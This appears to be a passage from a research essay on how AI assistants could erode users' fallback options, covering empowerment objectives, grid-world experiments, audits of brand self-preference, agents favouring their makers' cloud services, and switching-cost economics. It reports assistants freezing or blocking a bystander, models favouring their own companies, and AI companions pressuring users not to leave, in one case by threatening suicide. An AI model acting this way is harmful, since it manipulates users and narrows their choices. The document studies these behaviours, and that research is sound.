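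They specify that $\delta$ should be greater than $1-\gamma$, apparently because a much rarer failure would usually come too late to affect the robot's plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot mostly plans for the next hundred steps or so. If $\delta = 0.01$ and failure is permanent, about half the weight in those plans falls on a future in which the robot has failed. The designer's tools are then safe, because under Heitzig and Potham's score no number of new outcomes could make up for absorbing them.

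Short breakdowns protect her tools much less. If the assistant fails at the same 1 percent rate but recovers after one step, it is absent only about 1 percent of the time. It would then keep her tools if absorbing them made only one new outcome possible, but would absorb them if that made three possible. A developer who sets only the failure rate therefore leaves open whether the assistant will keep her tools.

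The developer would presumably choose both numbers. If each step is one day, a permanent failure rate of 1 percent per step means the assistant expects to last about 100 days on average. No company believes this about its product, so the rate has to be deliberately pessimistic. The assistant must also be kept from updating the rate from experience, because it would soon conclude that it hardly ever fails. Heitzig and Potham's design allows for this by adding the failures to the learned model from outside. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and an assistant could still be too optimistic about how well the accountant would cope without it.

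An assistant that pessimistically prepares for its own disappearance also gives up gains on all the days when it works, so a competitor with a lower $\delta$ would look better in a trial.

#### When the alternatives fail too

The simpler hedge models the assistant as switched off while the rest of the world keeps running. If the designer's invoicing program uses the same cloud servers as the assistant, the hedge wrongly counts the program as available on days when both would be down. Correcting this error may also remove the protection for her tools. With one-step breakdowns 1 percent of the time, the assistant stops keeping her tools for the sake of fallback power if more than about half of its breakdowns also disable them. It would then have some reason to find her a more independent fallback, if one was available and cheap enough.

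A second AI assistant may not be independent either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that AI systems of the same lineage share model weights, data, hardware or infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. Two assistants from rival companies would give the designer little redundancy if both companies rented the same model.

The corruption version of the hedge handles shared access better. A corrupted assistant could cancel any subscription whose password it holds, so only options it can't interfere with would count as fallback power. That would favour an accountant with her own copies of the records over a program that the assistant administers.

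#### How much redundancy survives

Planning for the assistant's failure protects the person's ability to manage without it, but doesn't necessarily preserve more than one way of doing a task. If one reliable invoicing program would be enough in the assistant's absence, a second adds nothing to that ability.

Spare tools are worth more when the tools are less reliable, but their value falls quickly with each added set. Suppose the designer's own tools work 90 percent of the time. When the assistant is absent, the first set raises her power from 0 bits to 1.70, and a second, independent set raises it to 1.97. Because the score gives extra weight to low power, the first set is worth about 13 times as much as the second. If the assistant is absent 1 percent of the time, adding one outcome to the 16 it already makes possible is worth about seven times as much as the second set. If the two cost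 the same and she can afford only one, the hedged assistant would still drop the second set.

The hedge protects the pause button only indirectly, by keeping her dependence gap narrow. It has no direct effect because a broken assistant is equally absent with or without the button. In the example of absorbed tools, the assistant tolerates being paused up to 34 percent of the time if she has kept her tools, but only up to about 6 percent if she has lost them.

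### The robot that opened a door

Heitzig and Potham make an attractive case for their objective. They prove that, in a simple setting with a perfectly rational person, the robot would do at least as well by binding itself to a course of action in advance, because the person can then plan around it. They also show that the robot would ask for confirmation before carrying out some orders. For example, it asks once if the person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and discounts the future by 1 percent per step. An irreversible order gives it a further reason to wait, because the person can't change her mind after the robot carries it out. An assistant like this might well check before deleting the designer's old accounts. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to teach people useful skills, which would raise $x$, but they describe this as intuition.

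In an experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, where a locked door stood between the person and a green square. Only the robot could open the door. The person's goal was to reach the green square, but the robot did not know this and counted every open cell as a possible goal. The robot first learned how the person would move towards each goal, then learned its behaviour only from the resulting measure of the person's power. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, it fetched the key, went to the door, unlocked it and moved out of the way.

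This is good evidence that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing the person's goal. The help also leaves her less dependent on the robot, because she can still use the unlocked door if the robot breaks down a minute later. But she had no other route for the robot to displace, and the robot had no way to make its help temporary. A more revealing version would let the robot choose between leaving the door unlocked and opening it each time she approached. If the robot opened the door instantly and never failed, both choices would score the same. Leaving the door unlocked would score higher only if pauses or failures were expected.

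In a less reassuring example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and the person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the ones she can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. Her power grows with each box, but the robot's grows faster.

### More independence than outages would justify

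Even a perfect forecast of outages may lead to too little fallback power. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in a model without empowerment rewards. They ask how much independent capability natural selection would preserve in a human population that relies on AI.

In their model, each person either maintains the ability to manage without AI or relies on it. Independence reduces a person's number of offspring by a fraction $c_H$ in normal times. An AI failure happens with probability $p_H$ per human generation, and only independent people have offspring when it does. If a fraction $f$ of people are independent, the long-run growth rate is

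$$p_H \log\big[f(1-c_H)\big] + (1-p_H)\log(1-c_H f)$$

Growth is highest when the level of independence is $f = p_H/c_H$, the chance of failure divided by the cost of being independent, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. The best level falls towards zero as AI becomes more reliable.

Control over AI has a different requirement. Lo and Zhao assume that people can restrict AI systems that serve themselves rather than humans, and that the strength of the restriction is proportional to $f$, the share of people who are independent. In their worked example, independence carries a 30 percent penalty, helping humans reduces an AI system's growth by 20 percent, and the strongest possible restriction is 50 percent. Systems that help humans then outgrow those that serve themselves only if more than 40 percent of people are independent. With a 0.2 percent chance of failure per AI generation and 25 AI generations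 per human generation (the low end of their range for today), selection would keep only about 16 percent of people independent.

The model is very stylised. People don't change their reliance on software mainly by having more or fewer children, and a failure that leaves every dependent person childless is extreme. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on these assumptions. People maintain alternatives as insurance in proportion to how often they expect to need them, which may be too little to preserve their ability to say no.

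This gives the designer a reason to set $\delta$ well above any honest forecast, or to set a minimum for the person's fallback power directly. Heitzig and Potham consider using long-term human power as a limit on what the robot may do. But with a reliable assistant, long-term power hardly depends on the fallback, so the limit would have to apply to $x$ itself.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a minimum of this sort for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have to be able to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies during an AI interruption, though not at the normal level of service. It finds that neither existing continuity law nor AI regulation imposes such a duty, and that the EU AI Act provides only that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that organisations need tested procedures for the changeover, as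 well as fallback systems and expertise. For the designer, the minimum might be as little as sending one invoice and meeting one tax deadline each year with the assistant switched off.

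## Experiments on AI systems: taking control from others and favouring themselves

So far, the worry about crowding out rests on what a perfect maximiser would do. Experiments show how trained systems behave, though none of them reproduces the designer's situation. In simulations, researchers have trained assistants to maximise empowerment, but the person who loses power is not the user. Audits of commercial language models test whether they favour their makers' products. This is closer to the designer's problem, but the results apply to an empowerment reward only by analogy.

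### The bystander in the hallway

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user typically starts boxed into a corner. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and both can stand on it at once, so neither gains when the other fails. The assistant can't see anyone's goal, and its reward depends only on the user's power.

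In one hand-built grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It learned to free the user by pushing a box aside. This blocked the hallway that the bystander needed, and the assistant never pulled the box back. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped out of the way and left the box alone, so the harm to the bystander was an unnecessary side effect. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

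In another grid, the assistant could move any box from a distance and freeze the bystander for four steps. Although its reward made no reference to the bystander, the assistant froze the bystander increasingly often during training, and the user's empowerment rose along with the freezing. This looks like deliberate exclusion, since the gain seems to come from stopping the bystander. The same harms appeared when the researchers replaced the reward with three other measures of the user's options, including the one Du and colleagues used for Lunar Lander.

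To test how far the hallway result depended on where things were, Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of that grid by moving the key and the goals. The bystander lost power in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, where the assistant couldn't push the box across. All 110 variations have the same walls and narrow hallway, though, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm needs a bottleneck of this kind.

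#### A milder verdict on empowerment

*When Empowerment Disempowers*, the November 2025 version of the work, concluded that rewards which ignore people's goals can look safe with one person present but go wrong with several. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, is less critical of empowerment rewards. It adds 400 computer-generated layouts and compares empowerment with goal inference. Where the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rate of disempowerment was 27 percent for assistants that maximised the user's empowerment and 96 percent for those that inferred the user's goal.

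Yang and colleagues suggest that noise from the bystander's movements explains the difference, but that noise ought to affect an empowerment maximiser too. The difference may come from how they estimate empowerment. Their estimate records only where the user could be standing a few steps later, so a bystander on the far side of the grid has no effect on it. An assistant whose goal is to get the user to a particular square has reason to take the whole route into account. If that is right, the empowerment assistant was gentler partly because its estimate covered only the next few steps.

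The revision also proves a theorem about when an assistant must leave the bystander worse off than a reference assistant would. An action is a *local tradeoff* if, compared with another action available at the same moment, it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Closing a hallway is a local tradeoff if it helps the user. Suppose the assistant makes local tradeoffs more often than the reference assistant does. The bystander ends up worse off if the number of extra tradeoffs, multiplied by the smallest loss each one causes the bystander, is larger than everything the bystander could gain from other differences between the two assistants. For example, if the assistant makes 0.3 more tradeoffs per episode and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, the loss is at least 0.15 bits, so the bystander is worse off even with other gains of up to 0.1 bits.

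The theorem is close to bookkeeping, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose tradeoffs. Its advantage is that it applies just as well to a single person. Replace the bystander's empowerment with the designer's fallback power, and the tradeoffs become actions that increase what she can do today while reducing what she could do without the assistant. Absorbing her tools is one of these. (The substitution is not in the paper.)

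#### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The user, however, earned significantly less reward than with the ordinary assistant. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the remedy, but in the revision they say that an assistant that accepts this loss may be better aligned with what society wants. Both rewards require the assistant to know what each person can do, which gets harder as more people are added to the sum.

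Even a perfect version of this remedy would protect the accountant's own power, not the designer's access to her accountant. If the accountant drops the designer for a better client, the accountant's empowerment goes up, and the sum might too.

The same gap limits what the whole experiment can show about crowding out. The bystander never does anything for the user, so the user loses nothing when the hallway closes. The simulated user follows a fixed route-planning program, so it can't forget a skill or come to rely on the assistant. Two small changes would make the experiment a much closer test of crowding out. The researchers could let the bystander move boxes for the user, and they could remove the assistant after training to see how far the user gets.

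### What a name does to a model's preferences

An assistant built on a language model would start with that model's existing tendencies. Ellis and colleagues, for example, trained their coding assistant from an existing Llama model. If such models already favour their makers, an empowerment reward would have to remove that tendency or work around it.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, two of which are relevant here. *Brand bias* means making the model's own company or products look better than others, and the prompts for it include questions such as which chatbot is best. *User retention* means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, and the prompts for it come from people who say they need a friend. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini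 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged the replies. The table gives the share of replies that showed each pattern for six of the models.

| Model | Brand bias | User retention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 93% |
| Average of all 14 | 29% | 77% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The retention figures are also less alarming than the category's name suggests, because an answer can fall into the category without discouraging the person from leaving or seeking other help. For example, a warm answer to someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to can count as fostering friendship.

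The brand figures may partly reflect how well known each model was. GPT-4 was the best-known model of its time, so many models might have named it when asked for the best chatbot, but only OpenAI's would have been marked down for it. Mistral 7B may have scored just 1 percent partly because people seldom called it the best. The judging models also agreed with human annotators about brand bias at only 0.44 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nor can a test of replies establish that any model was "explicitly designed" to favour its developer's products, as *DarkBench* says some were.

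#### Telling a model that it is its rival

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a way to tell whether a model favours itself because of its identity or because it is famous. They gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to put one name beside each word. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves in 87 to 98 percent of answers.

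When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, the preference disappeared. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions told the model what it was, while the programmers' interface did not. So they added one line that named the model, either correctly or incorrectly.

| GPT-4o's answers in favour of GPT | Against Gemini | Against Claude |
|---|---|---|
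| Public website | 98% | 90% |
| Programmers' interface, no name given | 53% | 51% |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| Told that it is the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, although its preference for Gemini over GPT only dropped to about even when it was told that it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo. Telling a model that it was not ChatGPT didn't produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name isn't enough. The preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of answers under its own name, and in 10 percent when told that it was Gemini.

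Lehr and colleagues also tested tasks closer to business advice than word games are, asking for ratings of job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. When assigned the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 and 5.12. Ratings significantly favoured the option associated with the assigned name in 20 of 24 such tests. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, which could decide a close call but would seldom put a clearly worse product ahead. Asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect.

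This suggests that whoever writes the hidden instructions can choose which company benefits. If a bank offered the designer an assistant under its own brand, the preference might shift to the bank's products, whichever company had trained the model. It also means a developer could train a model purely for empowerment and then introduce a commercial preference by giving the model a name.

#### No detectable taste for its own prose

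Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no reliable sign that models choosing between texts favour their own writing beyond a general preference for model-written text. He used data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Laurito and colleagues had shown that models choose model-written text much more often than people do.

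To answer this, Żatuchin subtracted each writer's general appeal to the models and each model's general preference for model-written text. This left a premium of 1.9 percentage points for a model's own text, with a 95 percent interval from -0.8 to 4.6. Reshuffling the labels gave a premium at least that large 14 percent of the time. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result bears on its business. Anyone can recompute the figures from public data.

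These findings are compatible because the studies tested reactions to different things. Lehr and colleagues showed models a name and told them whether it was theirs. The descriptions in Żatuchin's data carried no author's name, so a model could favour itself only by recognising its own style. Żatuchin also cites work in which labelling a text as the judge's own changed the score the judge gave it. The questions in *DarkBench* named companies and products, so it is closer to the experiments of Lehr and colleagues, but it lacks their check for fame.

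The models' shared preference for AI-written text could matter more to the designer than the preference Żatuchin looked for. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over a person's between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. If the designer's assistant compares offers from several accountants, an accountant who writes their own letters may lose to one who uses a chatbot. The designer may then lose a good accountant even though the assistant's maker gains nothing.

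### Agents that choose tools and suppliers

An assistant's preferences have more lasting effects when it acts on them. Suppose the designer asks an AI agent to build a website where clients can log in, upload files and pay. The agent has to choose companies to provide storage, logins and other services, and she may never look at the code. She could change assistants the next day, but moving the website to other suppliers would mean rewriting parts of it.

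*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 20 programming tasks that several companies' services could handle. It compared ten models affiliated with a company that sells such services with three unaffiliated models. If the unaffiliated models choose Google's service half the time, a Google model shows bias only if it chooses that service more often. This comparison deals with much of the fame problem in *DarkBench*. The table gives the excess in percentage points for three of the affiliated models, first when they wrote a single piece of code and then when they worked as agents on a ten-file project.

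| Model | Company favoured | Single piece of code | Agent on a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 | 18.2 |

Six of the ten linked models showed a significant bias in single pieces of code. All seven of those tested as agents favoured their own company's services. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which slightly avoided Google's services in single pieces of code, favoured them by 16.3 points as an agent. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias in some and increased it in others. In the agent tests, the list cut Nova Pro's bias from 51 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

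The agents also tended to stay with the company they chose first. When the first file that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote used a Google service, Google's services made up about 90 percent of the choices in later files, even though those files did unrelated jobs. That doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that favoured Google throughout would produce the same pattern. The result for Qwen 3.6 Plus is more suggestive, though it rests on only about nine runs. The model started with a service from its maker, Alibaba, in just 4.5 percent of its 200 runs, but in those runs it used Alibaba for about 78 percent of the later choices.

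Catal and colleagues stress that their measurements of what the code contained are not evidence of intent. A company's models may simply have been trained on more of its documentation. The designer's website is equally hard to move whatever the cause.

#### Who gets the work

Agents also choose other AI models to help them. *DecisionBench* (2026) recorded which of eleven models an agent delegated work to, and compared the share that went to models from the agent's own company with the share expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 chose its own company's models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it delegated only 52 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, with 594 delegations each, chose theirs about 1.5 times as often as expected. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected. Random choice is a rough standard because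 some models suit a task better than others, but the variation between agents suggests that language models do not generally favour their own company's models.

Models also favour some tools for reasons unrelated to ownership. *BiasBusters* (2025) gave seven models sets of tools that did the same job, and found that they either fixed on one provider or favoured tools listed earlier. The choice depended most on how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request. Small changes to a description could redirect the choice, and repeated exposure to one provider during training strengthened the preference for it. An accountant could therefore lose the designer's business only because she describes her services in unusual words.

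#### Preferences that most models share

In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues studied how 12 models choose products, hotels and research papers from real search results. They compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, all 12 preferred Walmart, most preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

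The preference often outweighed quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent took the worse item 68 percent of the time in the typical case. When the sites were reversed, it did so only 2 percent of the time.

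This seems to contradict *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), which found that a well-known brand's lead is easy to overcome. The study gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the specifications were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But they recommended an invented brand half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher.

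The likely explanation is how much information the models had. Chu and Hou gave them complete specifications in the same format, so a small difference in rating was easy to spot. Real search results leave things out, and Song and colleagues found that models fill the gaps with assumptions about the site. Supplying the missing details weakened the preference. Reputation therefore seems to matter most when the models have little other information, as is normal for a local accountant with a two-page website. But filling in the details doesn't always help enough. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of AI search, found that the same page ranked lower under an invented brand name than under its real one, and that rewriting pages to appeal to AI search didn't close the gap.

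In Chu and Hou's tests, fabricated claims of clinical proof also let an unknown brand beat the established one 73 percent of the time, even though the products were otherwise identical. A small supplier might have to choose between exaggerating its claims and not being recommended.

None of this favours the assistant's maker in particular, so it is weak evidence that assistants try to make themselves indispensable. It does show how the designer's alternatives could narrow without anyone intending it. It also makes it less useful for her to check the assistant's advice with a second company's assistant, which will probably lean towards the same well-known suppliers.

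### Companions that discourage leaving

Some AI systems also pressure users to keep using them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 people, most aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. All 16 gave interviews, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. The participants had used specialised services such as Replika and Character.AI as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

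Several users described companions that made it harder to stop using them. One user planned to delete the app after finishing an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another mentioned being tired of studying, and the companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A third user's companion started arguments and then blocked her. She used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay. In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to end the relationship.

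Other accounts concern the people around the user. One companion told a user that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her, and promised that it would always stay by her side. Another asked a user why she was with someone else and claimed that it could be better than her boyfriend. But the companion whose farewell had made a user doubt her decision told her on another occasion that going out and talking to people might be good for her, and added that she would always have it in the meantime.

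Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to hold on to their users. The commercial motive is plausible, and the case of the paid messages fits it well. But interviews and selected excerpts can't show how a company trained its model. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a novel. The model may have been rewarded for keeping people in conversation, or it may have been imitating a possessive character. Romantic fiction in the training data and the user's earlier messages could produce similar lines.

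The reports are much better evidence about effects on users. They show that people have received messages like these and that some hesitated to leave as a result. They don't establish how common this is, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, and participants chose which chats to share. Some participants were also recalling conversations from years earlier.

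Researchers could test whether training makes an assistant try to keep users from leaving. They could take two copies of one model, reward only one for longer conversations, give both the same character to play, and have test users say goodbye to each. Repeating the experiment with a reward for the user's empowerment instead would show whether an assistant trained to empower people lets them go more easily.

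## What the economics of switching costs and exclusion predicts

The designer's alternatives can disappear even if no AI system favours its maker or pressures anyone to stay. When leaving a provider is expensive, customers stay, and rivals that can't win customers eventually close. Economists have studied such markets mainly since the 1980s. Their models are about companies that seek profit, so each result needs a separate check before it applies to an assistant trained on an empowerment reward. (The examples use invented prices and payoffs.)

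### A bargain, then a higher price

Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, starts with two identical companies and one customer who buys twice. Suppose the companies sell assistants, the designer buys a year at a time, and serving her costs either company 200 euros a year. Once she has settled in with one, switching to the other would cost her 150 euros in time and trouble. In the first year, neither company can commit to a price for the second.

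The second year is easier to work out first. The rival can't charge less than 200 euros without losing money, and the designer would also have to spend 150 on moving. Her provider can therefore charge just under 350 and keep her, which earns it a profit of 150. Both companies foresee this in the first year, so each is willing to lose up to 150 euros to win her, and competition pushes the first price down to 50. With cost $c_t$ in year $t$ and switching cost $s$, the prices are

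$$p_1 = c_1 - s, \qquad p_2 = c_2 + s, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = c_1 + c_2$$

She pays 400 euros over the two years, the same as if switching were free, whether or not she saw the increase coming. So *lock-in*, which means staying with a provider because switching costs exceed the gain from a better alternative, need not cost the customer anything overall.

Farrell and Klemperer warn that this result is fragile. If moving cost her 300 euros, the first-year price would have to be minus 100. A company that can't pay people to join would charge nothing in the first year and 500 in the second, and keep 100 euros of profit. Low prices followed by high ones also distort what people buy. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) gives the example of people who buy a better printer than they need because it is cheap, then print too little because the ink is expensive. Companies may also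 prefer to charge their own loyal customers more rather than compete for each other's. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer says there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though the few laboratory experiments suggest that switching costs raise profits.

The second-year price also depends on how the rival is doing. If losing customers raises the rival's cost of serving the designer from 200 to 260 euros, her provider can charge 410. If the rival closes, her provider can charge up to what the assistant is worth to her, which might be 800. The rival can therefore save her up to 450 euros a year even if she never uses it. But it adds nothing to her channel capacity if it duplicates a reliable assistant.

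### What makes an assistant expensive to leave

In Farrell and Klemperer's definition, a customer faces a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. The investment can be money, but it is often time spent setting up a product or learning how it works.

| Source of the cost | Familiar example | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A software package | Habits, such as knowing how to phrase a request and which jobs need checking |
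| Stored data | Customer records in one company's format | The assistant's accumulated memory of clients, prices and preferences |
| Transactions | Closing one bank account and opening another | Connected accounts and delegated permissions, which she must cancel and grant again |
| Complementary products | Ink that fits only one printer | Templates and add-ons that work only with this assistant |
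| Contracts | A frequent-flyer scheme | Annual plans and unused credit |
| Psychology | Preferring what one has already chosen | Attachment to a familiar assistant |

Learning costs and transaction costs affect fallback power differently because only transaction costs recur with every switch. Someone who has learned to use two programs can move between them freely, so the designer can easily go back to her old tax software until she forgets how to use it. But if she transferred her accountant's access to the bank records to the assistant, she would have to set up that access again even to return to the same accountant.

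Companies sometimes add to these costs on purpose. Klemperer describes how Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other manufacturers' blades wouldn't fit.

Estimates of switching costs vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer cite one of about 4 percent of the loan for Norwegian bank customers, and another of $3.43 for households changing breakfast cereal brands, which was more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals involves no data or paperwork, so either habit is very strong or the estimate includes differences in taste that the researcher couldn't observe. Most such studies also assume that customers ignore the future, although the theory is mainly about how today's choice affects later prices.

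### Early leads that harden

The designer's choice can also depend on what other people choose. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called *increasing returns*. He showed that early chance events can decide which technology takes the whole market.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, compete for freelancers who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half prefer A by 9 points on a usefulness scale, and the other half prefer B by 9 points. Each new customer makes an assistant 2 points more useful to later customers, because its developer fixes more problems and other companies write more add-ons for it.

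At first, everyone picks their own favourite, and A's lead rises or falls by one at random. But once A is five customers ahead, its extra customers are worth 10 points, which outweighs a 9-point preference for B. From then on, everybody picks A. In this example, one of the assistants wins the market after an average of 25 customers, and each is equally likely to win.

The winner can also be the worse choice. Suppose instead that all freelancers have the same tastes, that A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each customer, and that B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first freelancer picks A, and so does everyone else. The eleventh gets 20 points from A but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen B. Because B is still worth only 8 points, persuading the eleventh to choose it would take a subsidy worth more than 12 points, and that amount grows by 1 with each further customer. This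 is why Arthur argues that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to keep typewriter keys from jamming. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the details of that story and doubt that such effects matter much in general. Klemperer thinks that general doubt is a minority view. He also points out that early typists had no practical way to wait for a better keyboard, so we can learn little from QWERTY's survival about whether waiting would have been worthwhile.

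Increasing returns don't always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if their gains from adoption level off. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine coexisted until the 1920s because one could handle a wider range of cotton. Assistants might share their market for similar reasons, or because a popular one becomes slow when its servers are full.

Something like Arthur's process could also happen within one person's working life. Each job the assistant does for the designer gives it more information about her business, so it does the next job better. The accountant also learns from the designer's jobs but gets fewer of them. If the accountant happens to be on holiday during one busy week, that may be enough to move the tax work to the assistant for good.

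Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument to delegation across a whole society. Hila argues that even when each person adapts sensibly to AI by delegating more, shared standards of knowledge can fall, and nobody can restore them alone. Hila adds that better communication and institutional rules could prevent this.

### When excluding a rival pays

A provider might also push its rivals out deliberately. Economists use the term *foreclosure* for conduct by a dominant provider that denies rivals the customers or access they need to compete. It isn't obvious that a dominant provider would gain from foreclosure, and economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that it often wouldn't.

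Suppose one company has the only capable assistant, and an invoicing add-on works only with that assistant. The two together are worth 60 euros a month to the designer. Several firms make the add-on and compete its price down to their cost of 10 euros, so the company can charge 50 for the assistant. If it blocks those firms and supplies the add-on itself, it can charge 60 for the pair but must spend 10 on the add-on, so it is no better off. If another firm's add-on makes the pair worth 65 euros, the company gains by allowing it, because it can then charge 55 for the assistant.

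#### Starving a rival of customers

This reasoning works for an add-on that is useless without the assistant, but many products are useful alone, and their makers have fixed costs. *Tying* means selling one product only together with another. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that a monopolist in one market can profit from tying if only a few firms compete in the second product's market. Garces (2012), in *An Introduction to Whinston’s Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, credits this paper with the first formal proof that tying can shut out competitors.

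For example, suppose that 100 freelancers buy an independent invoicing program. Its maker earns 5 euros a month from each, or 500 in all, and has fixed costs of 300 a month for staff and servers. The assistant company then starts selling its assistant only with its own invoicing program, and 60 of the freelancers need the assistant. The independent maker now earns only 200 euros a month from its remaining 40 customers, which doesn't cover its costs, so it closes. Those 40 freelancers then have only one place to buy invoicing software, and the assistant company can charge them more. Without the fixed costs, the independent maker could have stayed open with 40 customers.

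#### Protecting the first market

Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman gave a different reason for exclusion, which applies even to add-ons. A firm with a popular invoicing add-on might use its customers, revenue and experience to launch its own assistant. Blocking the add-on is then profitable for the company that sells the existing assistant, even if it earns nothing extra on invoicing, because it protects the 50 euros a month the company earns on the assistant. US authorities made a similar argument about Microsoft and web browsers.

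#### Customers who ignore each other

A provider can also ask customers to sign exclusive contracts. Suppose that ten freelancers use one provider, and that a cheaper rival would enter the market if at least six of them were free to join it. The rival's entry would save each freelancer 10 euros a month and cost the provider 8 euros of profit on each. (The freelancers gain more than the provider loses because they would use a cheaper service more.)

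The provider can keep the rival out by signing up just five of the ten freelancers, since that leaves the rival with only five possible customers. Paying those five 10 euros each to give up the rival costs 50 euros, and keeping the rival out is worth 80. The Chicago argument that the provider can't afford this assumes it must pay all ten, which would cost 100 euros. If every freelancer expects the others to sign anyway, each will sign for almost nothing, because one refusal wouldn't bring the rival in. Those who sign have no reason to consider the freelancers who would have preferred a choice.

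### Hold-up and the second source

Lock-in can also harm a provider by making customers afraid to commit. Suppose the designer could build a client portal that runs only on her assistant. It would cost her 600 euros to build and bring in 1,000. Once she has built it, the provider could raise its fees by almost 1,000 euros before she would abandon the portal, leaving her with a loss of nearly 600. Economists call this *hold-up*. If she foresees it, she won't build the portal, and the provider won't earn anything from it either.

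One remedy is for the provider to compensate the designer in advance, which Farrell and Klemperer discuss. Another is *second-sourcing*, where a provider helps a competitor supply the same thing. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini studied it in the 1980s as a way for a monopolist to make its promises credible. If the designer could move the portal to a second supplier for 100 euros, the provider could raise its fees by only about 100 euros. She would gain at least 300 euros by building the portal, and the provider would keep a customer with more work to do.

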